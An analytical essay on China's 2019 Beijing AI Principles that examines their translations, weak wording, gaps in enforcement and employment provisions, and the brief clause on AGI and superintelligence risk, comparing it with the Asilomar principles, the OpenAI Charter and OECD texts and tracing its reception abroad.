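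Foreigners know the principles almost entirely in translation, so it matters how faithful the official English is to the Chinese. The blogger greentfrapp, who worked from the Chinese original, found no significant difference "except for some mistranslations", but did not list them. The blogger's notes also omit the principle on controlling risks and give only the title of the last clause, so they can't be used to check whether the Chinese terms for AGI and superintelligence match the English ones exactly.

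At least two English versions are in circulation. In the one with the note on the release, the principles support "the construction of a community of common destiny" and AI that benefits "mankind and nature". The German reprint has "a human community with a shared future" and "humankind" instead. The wording is otherwise practically the same, down to the faulty phrase that AI should not be "used to against, utilize or harm human beings". Packt Hub's summary, from about a week after the release, also refers to a human community and a shared future, so the German journal did not introduce that wording later.

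Both phrases almost certainly translate 人类命运共同体, a slogan of Xi Jinping's foreign policy for a world whose countries depend on one another. 命运 means fate or destiny, so "common destiny" is the more literal version, while "shared future" sounds less fatalistic in English. The Chinese text of the national principles uses the same slogan, which the English version published by the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) translates as "a human community with a shared future". The choice of phrase therefore does not mark a difference in policy. By using the slogan, the drafters framed their initiative in the leadership's language, as Chinese institutions commonly do.

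Xinhua's story contains a third English version of some clauses, which its reporters probably translated from the Chinese themselves. They wrote that AI "shall not be used to counter, use, or harm people", where the official English has "should not", and "independence" where BAAI has "autonomy". The national principles use the verb 应 for their requirements, and the Beijing text very likely does the same. 应 can be translated as either "should" or "shall", but "shall" makes the principles sound like a statute in English, so a reader who learned of them from Xinhua could think them stricter than they are.

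Zeng told Xinhua that the principles reflected "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". He hoped they would lead to close cooperation between institutions and countries, and he called the development of AI a common challenge for all humanity.

This fits his earlier argument for linking the existing documents, which he made again in his 2020 slides. By then his platform had collected at least 76 sets of principles from around the world, and none covered more than 70% of the detailed topics it tracked. He concluded that such proposals should complete one another, not compete. A text only in Chinese would have been of little use for that purpose, since most people who wrote and compared AI principles abroad could not have read it.

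## What the principles say on research, use and governance

The official English text of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* has fewer than a thousand words, and each principle consists of a title and one to three sentences. TechNode (2019) considered the separate headings for research, use and governance an advantage over the OECD's five single-sentence principles. But the headings are only a rough guide to the contents. For example, the rule against using AI to harm people is under research and development.

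"Should" is the strongest verb in the text. The table shows who should act under each of the first fourteen principles and which verbs the official English text uses.

| Principle | Who has to act | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Do Good | No one named | "should be designed and developed" |
| For Humanity | No one named | "should serve", "should not be used" |
| Be Responsible | Researchers and developers | "should have", "take concrete actions" |
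| Control Risks | No one named | "should be made" (of efforts) |
| Be Ethical | No one named | "should take", then "may include" |
| Be Diverse and Inclusive | No one named | "should reflect" |
| Open and Share | No one named | "it is encouraged" |
| Use Wisely and Properly | Users of AI systems | "should have" |
| Informed-consent | No one named | "should be taken", "should be established" |
| Education and Training | No one named | "should be able to receive" |
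| Optimizing Employment | No one named | "should be taken" (of attitudes), "should be encouraged" |
| Harmony and Cooperation | No one named | "should be actively developed" |
| Adaptation and Moderation | No one named | "should be actively considered", "should match" |
| Subdivision and Implementation | No one named | "should be actively considered", "should be actively promoted" |

Only two of the fourteen principles name who must act. Chinese sentences often omit the subject, so a literal translation may partly explain this. Readers can usually guess that the first heading is addressed to developers and the third to governments and other public bodies, but a guess is weak grounds for a complaint against a particular company or ministry.

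In her essay for Nesta, Gal called the Beijing text an applied approach to ethics, with "detailed and action-oriented" goals and best practices. This description fits a few clauses, such as those on training and on withdrawing data. Most others describe a quality that AI should have, and an outsider could not easily check whether a firm had achieved it.

### The seven principles on research and development

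Under the Do Good principle, AI should promote the progress of society and civilisation and the sustainable development of nature and society, and should benefit all mankind and the environment. The environment is prominent for a text of this kind. In slides from November 2020, Zeng put the Beijing principles under "AI for Sustainable Development" and Stanford's and Japan's work under human-centred AI. However, the principle sets no limits on, for example, the electricity a developer may use to train a system, and almost any developer can claim that its product promotes progress.

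The principle "For Humanity" contains the only outright prohibition in the first fourteen principles, a badly translated sentence against using AI "to against, utilize or harm human beings", where "utilize" presumably means "exploit". Under the same principle, research should conform to human values and the overall interests of mankind, and should "sufficiently" respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights, though the document does not define "sufficiently".

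In slides discussing AI against COVID-19, Zeng observed that very few AI applications have an end date announced before their use begins, and he seems to have regarded announcing one as exactly what "For Human" means in practice. He also presented a survey of 1,137 people from every province of China and ten other countries. The respondents thought privacy could not be ignored even in the pandemic, but they were more willing to allow access to their facial data when security concerns were pressing.

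Under "Be Responsible", researchers and developers should consider the ethical, legal and social risks of their products and take concrete action to reduce and avoid them. This is the most demanding of the seven research principles because it names the people responsible and asks them to act. The state news agency's English story, which China Daily (2019) carried, used softer wording, in which developers "try their best" to control and avoid the risks.

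The "Control Risks" principle covers four technical qualities of an AI system: maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability. A robust system keeps working when conditions change, and a controllable one stays under human direction. Improving these qualities is meant to protect the data, the system itself and its surroundings. The principle calls for "continuous efforts" but sets no minimum level of safety for putting a system on the market, so a developer who makes a dangerous system slightly safer every year has arguably complied.

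Be Ethical calls for design methods that make a system trustworthy. These "may include" making the system as fair as possible, reducing bias, improving transparency, and making the system easier to trace, audit and hold accountable, so no single item is required. The principle applies accountability to the system itself. The national principles of June 2019 are clearer about accountability because they call for a mechanism to settle the responsibilities of developers, users and beneficiaries, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’*.

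Under "Be Diverse and Inclusive", developers should design AI to benefit as many people as possible, especially those whom AI applications tend to neglect. The principle does not mention who should be on the design teams, which many Western discussions of diversity in AI also cover.

Open and Share is the most weakly worded of these principles. It encourages open AI platforms, where outside developers can use shared tools or data, to "avoid data/platform monopolies". It also aims to share the benefits of AI as widely as possible and give different regions and industries equal opportunities. A company that holds far more data than its rivals can train better systems, attract more customers with them and so collect still more data. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which run some of China's largest platforms, all belonged to the alliance that endorsed the principle.

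The remedy was mild enough for them to accept, since the principle mentions neither competition law nor any duty to share data with rivals. An open platform may even strengthen the company that owns it, if smaller firms build their products on its tools and cannot easily leave. BAAI was not alone in its concern, as the committee's national principles repeated the warning about data and platform monopolies three weeks later.

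### The three principles on use

The principle "Use Wisely and Properly" covers "users of AI systems", who should have the knowledge and ability to run a system as its designers intended and understand its effects well enough to avoid misuse and abuse. This standard suits a hospital or factory that operates an AI system better than it suits a member of the public, who usually cannot find out how a recommendation or credit score was produced.

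The principle on informed consent has two parts. The first calls for measures to ensure that stakeholders give sufficient informed consent to a system's impact on their rights and interests, but does not name who should take these measures. greentfrapp, who read the Chinese, took the awkward official English ("are with sufficient informed-consent") to mean that stakeholders should know of the impacts and consent to them. In medicine, consent includes the right to refuse treatment, but the Beijing principle does not cover what happens when a stakeholder refuses.

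The second part calls for "reasonable data and service revocation mechanisms", meaning ways to withdraw one's data or leave a service, when something unexpected happens. These mechanisms should probably be ready in advance, although the literal wording has organisations set them up only after the trouble starts, which would be late. This part protects "users", while the first part protects "stakeholders", a wider group that includes people affected by a system they never chose to use. The national principles likewise ask for better ways to revoke permission to use personal data.

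The Education and Training principle says that stakeholders should be able to get help adapting to AI "in psychological, emotional and technical aspects". The first two are unusual, since most retraining policies are about skills. The drafters seem to have expected AI to disturb people as well as make their skills out of date. The principle does not specify who should provide or pay for the training.

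### The governance principles and the "malicious AI race"

Under the Optimizing Employment principle, people should be "inclusive" about AI's potential effect on jobs, which here probably means tolerant or open-minded, and "cautious" about promoting applications that could have "huge impacts" on employment. This wording resembles a standard phrase in Chinese regulation, "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎), which describes officials leaving a new industry room to grow while watching for serious harm. The principle also encourages experiments with new forms of work that use people's particular strengths.

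The Beijing AI Principles are unusual in suggesting that a useful, working technology be held back because of its effect on jobs. The caution applies only to huge impacts, but China Daily made it seem far broader by reporting that promoters of AI should take precautions with any application that may affect employment.

Harmony and Cooperation calls for cooperation across disciplines, sectors, organisations and regions, "so as to avoid malicious AI race". The English does not specify whether the race is between companies or countries, but it probably means both, since the principle lists both "cross-organizational" and "global" cooperation. At the release, Zeng stressed the international side, saying that only worldwide coordination could produce AI that benefits both humanity and nature.

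The word "malicious" implies that some competition is acceptable. China's 2017 national plan aimed to lead the world in AI, so a Beijing institute could hardly have condemned racing altogether. But the principle does not explain how to recognise a malicious race. Possible tests include whether competitors skip safety checks to release a product first, or whether one side tries to damage the other's research. The principle also does not mention any of the usual means of restraining a race, such as agreed limits, inspections or advance notice of dangerous work. It relies on the hope that people who cooperate and exchange experience will compete less harmfully.

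Under Adaptation and Moderation, people should actively consider revising principles, policies and regulations as AI develops. Governance should match the state of the technology so that it neither blocks proper uses nor lets AI harm society and nature. This would apply to the Beijing principles themselves, though they include no procedure or date for review. The national principles have a similar item called agile governance, and Zeng's 2020 slides give the use of AI against COVID-19 as an example of it.

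"Subdivision and Implementation", which greentfrapp translated more naturally as "detailed and practical", calls for more specific guidelines for particular fields, and for their application throughout research, development and use. Zeng acted on this himself, and by November 2020 he was presenting *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, a set of principles from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance that treats children as a vulnerable group needing special attention. It has nineteen points under four headings, two of which, "be responsible" and "control risks", repeat titles from the 2019 text. Others are particular to children, such as quality education and letting children express their wishes.

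Zeng also led principles on AI for biodiversity and for climate action, and a declaration on brain-computer interfaces, according to the biographies in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*. The biographies also list Enmeng Lu, a research engineer at the Institute of Automation, as a drafter of the Beijing principles and a contributor to all of these later texts, none of which is about employment.

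### Optimizing symbiosis

The Beijing principles use the phrase "Optimizing Symbiosis" once, in quotation marks, for the "philosophy" with which people should jointly cope with the impact of AI. In biology, symbiosis is a close association between different organisms that often benefits both. Gal reported that Zeng said the phrase refers to harmony in Chinese philosophy, where all forms of life evolve in harmony rather than in competition. Zeng thought this especially relevant to relations between people and machines.

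Zeng's 2020 slides trace the idea to Confucian harmony of about 500 BCE and apply it within the self, the family and government, among races and countries, and between humans and AI. He quoted a phrase from the *Book of Documents*, one of the Chinese classics, about working together with a common purpose (和衷共济). He also wrote "Be in Harmony, yet be different!", which echoes a saying of Confucius that good people live in harmony without becoming alike. The slides also cite the Japanese concept of *wa* and the African philosophy of Ubuntu, in which a person exists through others.

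The phrase could therefore mean two things in 2019. The sentence it appears in is about cooperation among disciplines, organisations and countries. Zeng used it the same way at the release, when he hoped that cooperation between institutions and countries would "achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis". An endorser could accept this as ordinary diplomatic language. In his explanation to Gal, Zeng extended the phrase to machines.

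Zeng developed this wider meaning later. The 2023 principles on symbiosis describe a society of at least nine forms of life, among them animals, plants, people with augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence. Duties are mutual, so AGI should respect people's privacy, and people should respect AGI's privacy as long as human safety is not at stake. *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, an undated later set of slides by Zeng, calls for a move from risk prevention, which he apparently regarded as passive, to optimizing symbiosis, which he apparently saw as active. He argued that aligning AI with human values is not enough, because human values will also have to change.

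The 2019 text contains little of this. Under its For Humanity principle, AI should serve people, and none of the first fourteen principles entitles machines to human respect. The rest of the document treats AI as something that people make, use and govern, so its endorsers did not agree to the mutual duties of 2023.

Gal considered the related idea of "human-machine harmony" in the national principles unique in a field of human-centred documents. The idea is appealing because it covers how people will live with AI as well as how they will avoid being hurt by it. It is weak as guidance because two parties in conflict may both want harmony, and the word does not help decide which should give way. Zeng's slides define *wa* as members preferring a harmonious community to their personal interests, which suggests that individuals might be the ones to lose out. A worker who loses her job for the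 sake of general progress, for example, could reasonably doubt that the harmony includes her.

### An example: a warehouse that automates its sorting

Suppose a company has 300 people sorting parcels in a warehouse. It buys a system of cameras, software and robot arms from a developer. It plans to dismiss 240 of the workers and keep 60 to handle the parcels the machines reject. The software will also set the pace of the remaining staff and record how fast each one works. The company has asked the city for a subsidy towards the cost.

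The developer's duties come mainly from the principles on research and development. It should test the arms thoroughly, ensure that staff can stop them, and protect the camera recordings. It should keep records that let an inspector see why the software rated someone as slow, and check whether the ratings are unfair to older or disabled workers. Job losses are a social impact of the product, so the developer should also take concrete action to reduce them. It could design the machines to do the heavy lifting and leave more of the sorting to people, or it could argue that a training leaflet is a concrete action. The principles do not specify which is enough, or whether a developer should ever refuse a sale.

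The company, as the user of the system, should employ people who know how to run it and understand how it will affect the staff. It should tell the sorters in advance and obtain their informed consent, but the principles do not specify what happens if all 240 refuse. If their refusal is binding, they can veto the project, which the drafters are unlikely to have intended; otherwise, the company is only informing them. The sorters should also be able to receive training, but the principles do not specify who provides it, how long it lasts or who pays for it. The sorters may not benefit from the rule on withdrawing data, because it protects users, and here the user is the company.

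The 60 who stay face a different problem, which has a real parallel in food delivery. Zeng's 2020 slides describe delivery riders in China as "trapped" in a planning algorithm. If some riders delivered faster, the system required the same speed from the others, and those who failed lost money. Riders broke traffic rules to keep up, risking their lives. Zeng argued that the system did not understand what speeding up meant for a rider. He cited coverage of Meituan, one of BAAI's corporate backers, and its rival Ele.me.

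The warehouse software could do the same by setting everyone's target from the fastest sorter. It might be robust, reliable and controllable in the engineer's sense and still wear people out, because the harm comes from the goal the company chose. Zeng made this connection by quoting the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. In the Beijing text, the best support for the 60 is the For Humanity principle, which calls for respect for dignity and bans harming people. But that principle appears in the research and development section, so the company could reply that it applies to the developer.

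The city's officials would look to the governance principles, chiefly the call for caution about applications with huge impacts on employment. Whether that covers the warehouse depends on whether its job losses are counted alone or together with those at other warehouses. The loss of 240 jobs is small for a city the size of Beijing, and no single purchase would have a huge impact, but the total would be huge if every warehouse in the country did the same. The principle also concerns the "promotion" of such applications, which fits a city subsidy well but may not cover a company that pays for its own machines.

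Officials who took the call for caution seriously could first pay for a trial on one sorting line, make the subsidy depend on retraining, or write warehouse guidelines of the kind proposed under Subdivision and Implementation. They could also approve everything after a short study and describe that as cautious. The company would surely quote the principle on adaptation, under which governance should not hinder the proper use of AI.

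The OECD's *Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transition* covers the same problem. It says governments should work to ensure a fair transition, including through social dialogue, which normally means talks with employers and unions, and should provide training and support for people who lose their jobs. The OECD principle is not binding either, and it does not set how much support a worker should get. But it names governments as responsible, so a dismissed sorter would know whom to ask. The Beijing text goes further by suggesting caution about the automation itself, which the OECD principle does not.

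### What the fourteen principles leave out

The Beijing AI Principles do not define AI, "stakeholder", "user" or "huge impacts". The Ethical Norms for a New Generation of AI, which the ministry's expert committee issued two years later, are better in this respect. They apply to individuals, companies and other institutions, and they divide AI activities into management, research and development, supply and use, explaining each one. Under the Ethical Norms, the warehouse buying and operating the system would count as use, the developer selling it as supply, and the city's policy and supervision as management. The Beijing principles have no category for selling a system, although many problems arise when a system passes from the people who understand it to the people who run it.

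No body is responsible for applying the principles, so the dismissed sorters would have nowhere to complain. Within days, a rival Chinese text went somewhat further: the draft joint pledge of May 2019, drawn up under the industry ministry. Gal pointed to an article in the pledge that called for ethical reviews inside companies and for gradually building industry supervision. She thought this would bring noticeably stronger oversight if the pledge materialised.

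The Beijing text also has no penalties and, unlike the 2017 national plan, no deadlines. BAAI, a research institute, has no power to fine anyone, but it could have set a date for reviewing the text or for publishing examples of how endorsers had applied it.

The principles give no guidance on which should come first when two of them conflict, so each party can choose the one that suits it. Sharing data on an open platform may breach the privacy of the people it describes. One principle includes both the "overall interests of mankind" and a single person's freedom without ranking them. In the warehouse, cheaper deliveries for millions of customers count as doing good, but the sorters' jobs call for caution. A ranking might have been too rigid for so short a text, but the drafters could have stated, for example, that safety or basic rights come before efficiency.

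The principles set no specific limit on the state or the armed forces. They do not mention the police, the military, weapons or surveillance, and surveillance was the subject on which foreign critics concentrated. Taken literally, the ban on using AI to harm people would rule out many weapons, but the drafters would probably have named weapons if they had wanted to exclude them. In slides from 2020, Zeng did object to recognising faces and emotions in classrooms, a practice he found in China, America and the European Union, because it changed how teachers and students dealt with one another "in a bad and unreliable way". A school could have cited the 2019 principles on doing good and on education to defend such a system, and a parent could have cited those on privacy, dignity and consent to oppose it.

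## The clause on general and superintelligent AI

*Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* addresses general and superintelligent AI in its fifteenth principle, "Long-term Planning", which has two sentences and 38 words in the official English text. The first sentence encourages continuous research on the "potential risks" of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence. The second recommends considering "strategic designs" so that society and nature always benefit from AI. The principle is the last of five under governance, but the document's opening paragraph lists long-term planning alongside research, development, use and governance, as if it had its own heading.

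### Research on risks and "strategic designs"

In the first sentence, the word "potential" leaves open whether the risks are real, so a sceptic could support the research while expecting it to find nothing to worry about. The word "continuous" means that a single report would not be enough.

The second sentence sets a goal that allows for no failure at any time ("ensure", "always"), but it requires only that strategic designs be "considered". An institution could hold one meeting on such designs, reject them all and still claim to have followed the principle. The two principles just before this one use the phrase "actively considered", but this one omits "actively".

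The translation may exaggerate such small differences. "Encouraged" probably translates 鼓励, a common verb in Chinese policy documents. Officials use it to signal approval, and sometimes funding, without ordering anyone to act. The word means more from a ministry that controls research budgets than from a group of universities and institutes.

The drafters did not explain "strategic designs". The phrase could refer to the design of AI systems, such as building them so that their goals stay compatible with human interests, or to plans for institutions, such as laws, treaties and research programmes. Zeng probably had planning in mind, since his 2018 paper recommended a "strategic design" for AGI and discussed arranging for risks in advance. The second sentence also refers only to "AI", not to the three advanced kinds, so a plan for ordinary AI would count.

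### Why augmented intelligence is on the list

The Beijing AI Principles put augmented intelligence first in a list of technologies whose risks need study, alongside AGI and superintelligence. This is odd, because others used the phrase to reassure people. IBM stressed using its systems to "augment human intelligence", according to *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, and the American Medical Association preferred "augmented intelligence" in the title of its policy on AI in health care. In this usage, a person stays in charge and the machine helps.

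Zeng's 2020 slides, in which people and machines converge, suggest a reason for the grouping. The grouping widens the clause to dangers unrelated to a machine escaping control. For instance, people with brain implants might gain a lasting advantage over people without them, or the company that runs an implant might influence its wearer.

The grouping also makes the clause easier to satisfy. A hospital that studies whether doctors rely too much on scan-reading software is researching a risk of augmented intelligence. An endorser could cite such work for years without researching the risks of AGI.

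### "Society and nature" instead of "humanity"

Most statements about very advanced AI name humanity as the beneficiary. OpenAI's Charter describes the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, use almost the same words about superintelligence.

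Adding "nature" means that AI could fail the test even if every living person gained from it, for example if machines made people rich by exhausting rivers and forests. Environmental aims were not common in AI principles at the time. Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in only 14 of their 84 documents, against 73 for transparency. But the Montréal Declaration of 2017 had already looked beyond people by calling for promoting the well-being of "all sentient creatures", which Zeng and his colleagues singled out in their 2018 comparison. "Nature" is presumably broader, since it also includes things that cannot feel, such as forests and rivers.

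"Society" is vaguer than "humanity", since it can mean the society of one country. Under the Asilomar principles, superintelligence should benefit everyone "rather than one state or organization", but the Beijing clause has no such phrase. The opening paragraph and the first two Beijing principles refer to all mankind, so a narrow reading would go against the rest of the document. The clause also gives no guidance for cases where society and nature conflict, for example if a superintelligence restored ecosystems by severely restricting how people live.

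### What the clause leaves out

The clause does not specify what the "potential risks" are. They could be that criminals or armies misuse a powerful system, that one company or state uses it to dominate the others, or that the system pursues its own goals and nobody can stop it. These problems need different research. A computer security specialist could do little to prevent one company or state from dominating the others, and a treaty between states would not make a system's goals easier to understand.

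Two years later, a group that included BAAI's head, Huang Tiejun, was much more specific. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) traced the risks to models that people cannot explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. They proposed assessing an AGI by its capability, motivation and behaviour. During research, they wanted developers to verify the theory behind their systems, make the models explainable and strictly limit an AGI's basic values. During use, they wanted developers to select its motives, give it human values and prevent security problems that people cause.

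The third source is the most debatable, because a system might resist control without being conscious. Still, a clause that covered only the first two would have given researchers a clearer task. The paper does not prove that the endorsers could have agreed on such a list in 2019.

The clause does not require anyone in particular to do or fund the research. The second Asilomar principle is clearer on this point, as it calls for investment in AI to be accompanied by funding for research on its beneficial use. BAAI could have made a similar promise by setting aside a share of its grants to scholars for work on long-term risks.

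The clause also sets no conditions on building AGI or superintelligence, no threshold for extra duties, and no circumstances in which work should pause. The Future of Life Institute later campaigned for provisions of this kind. Its open letter of March 2023 called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Its statement of September 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, along with strong public support.

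It would be unfair to expect a ban in a text from 2019, when research leaders in Beijing thought AGI was remote. The Asilomar principles do not include a pause either. By 2026 Zeng was publicly putting safety ahead of speed. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), whose headline includes the words "Better slow than sorry", has excerpts from an interview with him on why safety should be the top priority.

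### The Asilomar principles of 2017

Five of the 23 Asilomar principles are under the heading "Longer-term Issues". Together they have 120 words, about three times as many as the Beijing clause.

| Asilomar principle | What it calls for | Closest Beijing wording |
|---|---|---|
| 19. Capability Caution | Avoiding strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI | None |
| 20. Importance | Planning for advanced AI with care and resources that match a possibly profound change in the history of life | "Long-term Planning" and "strategic designs", without resources |
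| 21. Risks | Planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact, especially for catastrophic or existential risks | Research on "potential risks", without mitigation |
| 22. Recursive Self-Improvement | Strict safety and control measures for systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves | None |
| 23. Common Good | Developing superintelligence only for widely shared ethical ideals and for all humanity | AI that is "beneficial to society and nature" |

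The Beijing clause partly implies the nineteenth Asilomar principle, because studying the risks of superintelligence would make little sense if superintelligence were certainly impossible. But the drafters took no position on how likely it is.

The twenty-first Asilomar principle differs most from the Beijing clause in its logic, because it ties effort to expected impact, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If an accident had one chance in a thousand of killing all eight billion people, its expected toll would be eight million deaths. On this reasoning, an unlikely disaster can deserve more effort than a likely but minor one. Critics object that nobody can estimate such probabilities confidently, and that a planner could justify almost any spending by choosing a large enough disaster. The Beijing clause avoids this dispute but doesn't indicate how much research would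 be enough.

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves its own design, then uses its greater ability to improve itself again. Progress could then become too fast for people to supervise. The Beijing text includes "controllability" in its principle on controlling risks, but applies it to AI systems in general. Zeng knew of the Asilomar provision, since his 2018 paper used it as an example of a trait to be "very cautious about". The omission from the Beijing text was therefore probably deliberate, perhaps to keep the clause short or make it easier to endorse.

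The Asilomar AI Principles use "must" in the principles on risks and on self-improvement, while the strongest word in the Beijing text is "should". Asilomar is also clearer about what is wrong with a race. Its fifth principle calls on teams to cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", whereas the Beijing text only warns against a "malicious" race.

The Beijing clause had one advantage over the Asilomar principles, because the universities and research institutes that endorsed the Beijing text can hire people and assign budgets. The 5,720 people who have signed the Asilomar principles, including many AI researchers, did so as individuals, who can rarely commit their employers.

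### The OpenAI Charter and the OECD principles

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 is a different kind of document because it sets out the organisation's promises about its own conduct. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which gives a rough way to tell whether AGI exists. OpenAI committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to promoting such research elsewhere. The Charter does not mention superintelligence, so the Beijing clause is broader.

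OpenAI feared that a race in the last stage before AGI would leave competitors no time for safety precautions. Its best-known promise was that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise had a weakness, since OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to building AGI. But it was specific enough for outsiders to notice a change. In April 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five new principles that did not include the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety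 problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a rival.

The endorsers of the Beijing clause promised nothing that they could later withdraw. This makes the clause more durable than a promise would be, but much less useful for holding an institution to its word.

The two documents also differ on openness. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in the future. The Beijing principles encourage open platforms and broad sharing, and their last clause does not address whether sharing should have limits when the technology is dangerous.

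The OECD principles, announced three days before the Beijing text, have no clause on AGI or superintelligence. TechNode found them bland and similar to almost every other government document on AI. One likely reason for the missing clause is that 42 governments had to accept every sentence, and some would have thought superintelligence too speculative for an official standard. BAAI needed only the agreement of institutions it already worked with.

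### How many other documents raised the subject

Surveys of AI principles support the claim that the clause was unusual, though they measure this poorly because only one of those described here, Zeng's 2018 study, has a separate category for AGI. That study found that most of the 27 documents it examined did not cover AGI.

Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents of 84 documents into eleven themes, from transparency to solidarity, none of which is AGI or long-term risk. Their sample included the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter, so at least two of the 84 addressed the subject. Such passages would have fallen under broad themes like avoiding harm or doing good. The sample had no Chinese documents, so the Beijing clause could not have changed the result.

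*Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a study from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 prominent documents and found a growing consensus. A search for common ground necessarily gives little attention to a subject that only a few documents raise.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) makes the strongest claim, that none of the 21 major guidelines it examined, including the Beijing, Asilomar, OpenAI and OECD texts, discussed "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats". This is wrong for the Asilomar principles, which refer to existential risks by name. It is true of the Beijing text only on a narrow reading, because that text mentions the risks of AGI and superintelligence but not malevolence or human extinction. At least three of the 21 documents dealt with AGI or superintelligence in some form.

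His method does not explain the mistake. He ignored isolated mentions in long documents but counted them in guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions. By his own count, the Beijing text has 766 words, the Asilomar principles 646 and the Charter 441. He may have been looking for a discussion of hostile machines and found research clauses and general cautions instead.

Hagendorff suggested that the subject was missing because most guidelines came from people with a background in computer science, while philosophers were more willing to speculate. He added that "real" experts generally considered the idea of strong AI rather absurd. The Beijing text is a counterexample, since a working AI researcher led the drafting. So is the Asilomar list, which more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed.

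The clause was rare, but the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter, both well known abroad, had already addressed the subject, as had Tencent in its own principle on future AGI. Unlike those three, which came from a non-profit, an independent laboratory and a private company, the Beijing text was endorsed by two of China's leading universities and two institutes of its state academy.

### Whether the clause mattered

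The best argument that the clause mattered begins with the drafters' choice to include it. Most AI principles ignored AGI, and a drafter who wanted only to look respectable would have done the same, without drawing criticism. The clause put AGI, which some Chinese researchers dismissed as science fiction, alongside privacy and fairness in a document backed by prestigious institutions. A young researcher in Beijing who wanted to study the risks of AGI could now cite a document that her own university had endorsed. Three weeks after the Beijing principles appeared, the science ministry's expert committee, on which Zeng sat, included a similar sentence in the national principles.

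The opposing argument is that endorsing the clause shows little about the endorsers' intentions, because a promise is good evidence of intention only if it would be inconvenient for someone who did not intend to keep it. The clause required no money, prohibited no project and set no date, so people who wanted to build AGI could accept it as easily as people who feared it.

Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different people. Including the clause reveals something about Zeng, who had already complained in print that others neglected the subject. It reveals much less about the endorsers, who endorsed all fifteen principles as a set and might have given the last one little thought. Their signatures show that they did not find the subject embarrassing, which was still useful to know in 2019.

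There is also some evidence that ethical principles in general have little effect. Hagendorff cites a controlled study from 2018 in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers faced eleven ethical decisions at work. Some first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing, but this made no statistically significant difference to either group's answers. The study is only indirect evidence about the Beijing clause, which was meant to encourage a line of research over many years. Funders and heads of department would influence that research more than an engineer's decision on a particular day.

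*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a study of Chinese academic writing on AI ethics, concludes that Chinese scholars knew the national principles of June 2019 better than the Beijing ones. Of the 110 publications it found that referred to ethical guidelines, 37 cited Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics and 21 cited the national principles. The national principles also have a sentence on long-term risk, so scholars could encounter the idea without anyone citing the Beijing clause.

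## How foreign observers read and cited the principles

Foreign readers of the Beijing AI Principles mostly noticed that the text resembled Western codes and that it was in tension with the Chinese state's use of AI to watch its citizens. Far fewer noticed the clause on AGI and superintelligence, and those who did usually gave it a sentence or less. A 2026 collection of Chinese warnings about AI quotes the lead drafter, Yi Zeng, but does not cite the principles.

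### Press and diplomats in the summer of 2019

Will Knight of MIT Technology Review wrote the early report that others reused most. It appeared within days of the release, and Finadium, a securities finance site, reprinted it at length. Knight wrote that the code "might signal a willingness from Beijing to rethink how it uses the technology". He noted that critics condemned the Chinese government for monitoring citizens with AI, yet the new guidelines looked remarkably similar to those of Western companies and governments. He thought readers could easily dismiss the talk of privacy and freedom as disingenuous, but he was surprised that people in Chinese policy circles were willing to discuss such things.

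Knight's article was partly about the trade war. The Trump administration had just restricted Huawei's business, and Knight presented the principles as a sign that the two sides could still talk. He quoted Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor in Beijing and co-chair of a new AI council at the World Economic Forum. Lee said the council had discussed how similar the Chinese and Western principles seemed, and that "this makes us quite optimistic". But Lee was not an outside judge, since he reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting of the science ministry's committee on AI governance, according to New America. The passages that Finadium reprinted quote the principle on privacy and dignity but do not mention AGI.

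Several other accounts depend on Knight's. EISMD posted only his opening paragraphs. The law firm CMS's *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), a short note published on 5 June, quotes his first two paragraphs and repeats his remark about disingenuous talk almost word for word. Its view that the principles were consistent with Western ones is therefore not independent of his, though it gives the correct release date. Hannover Messe's *China develops ethical guidelines for AI use*, a news item from the organisers of a German industrial fair, also relies on Technology Review. It adds the objection that such general wording allows very different interpretations, and that the Chinese government evidently saw no conflict with its planned social credit system, which would award points for good behaviour and deduct them for bad. None of these accounts mentions the AGI clause.

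TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, gave the clause on general and superintelligent AI half a sentence, as one reason for finding more substance in the Beijing text than in the OECD's. It did not discuss what research on superintelligence might involve or who would do it, and it was tired of AI principles in general. It quoted Chris Byrd, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who thought there were already enough AI principles and wanted to get into the details. TechNode considered a speech by Jason Si of Tencent the fullest public discussion of AI principles in China so far, but not detailed enough to persuade a sceptic.

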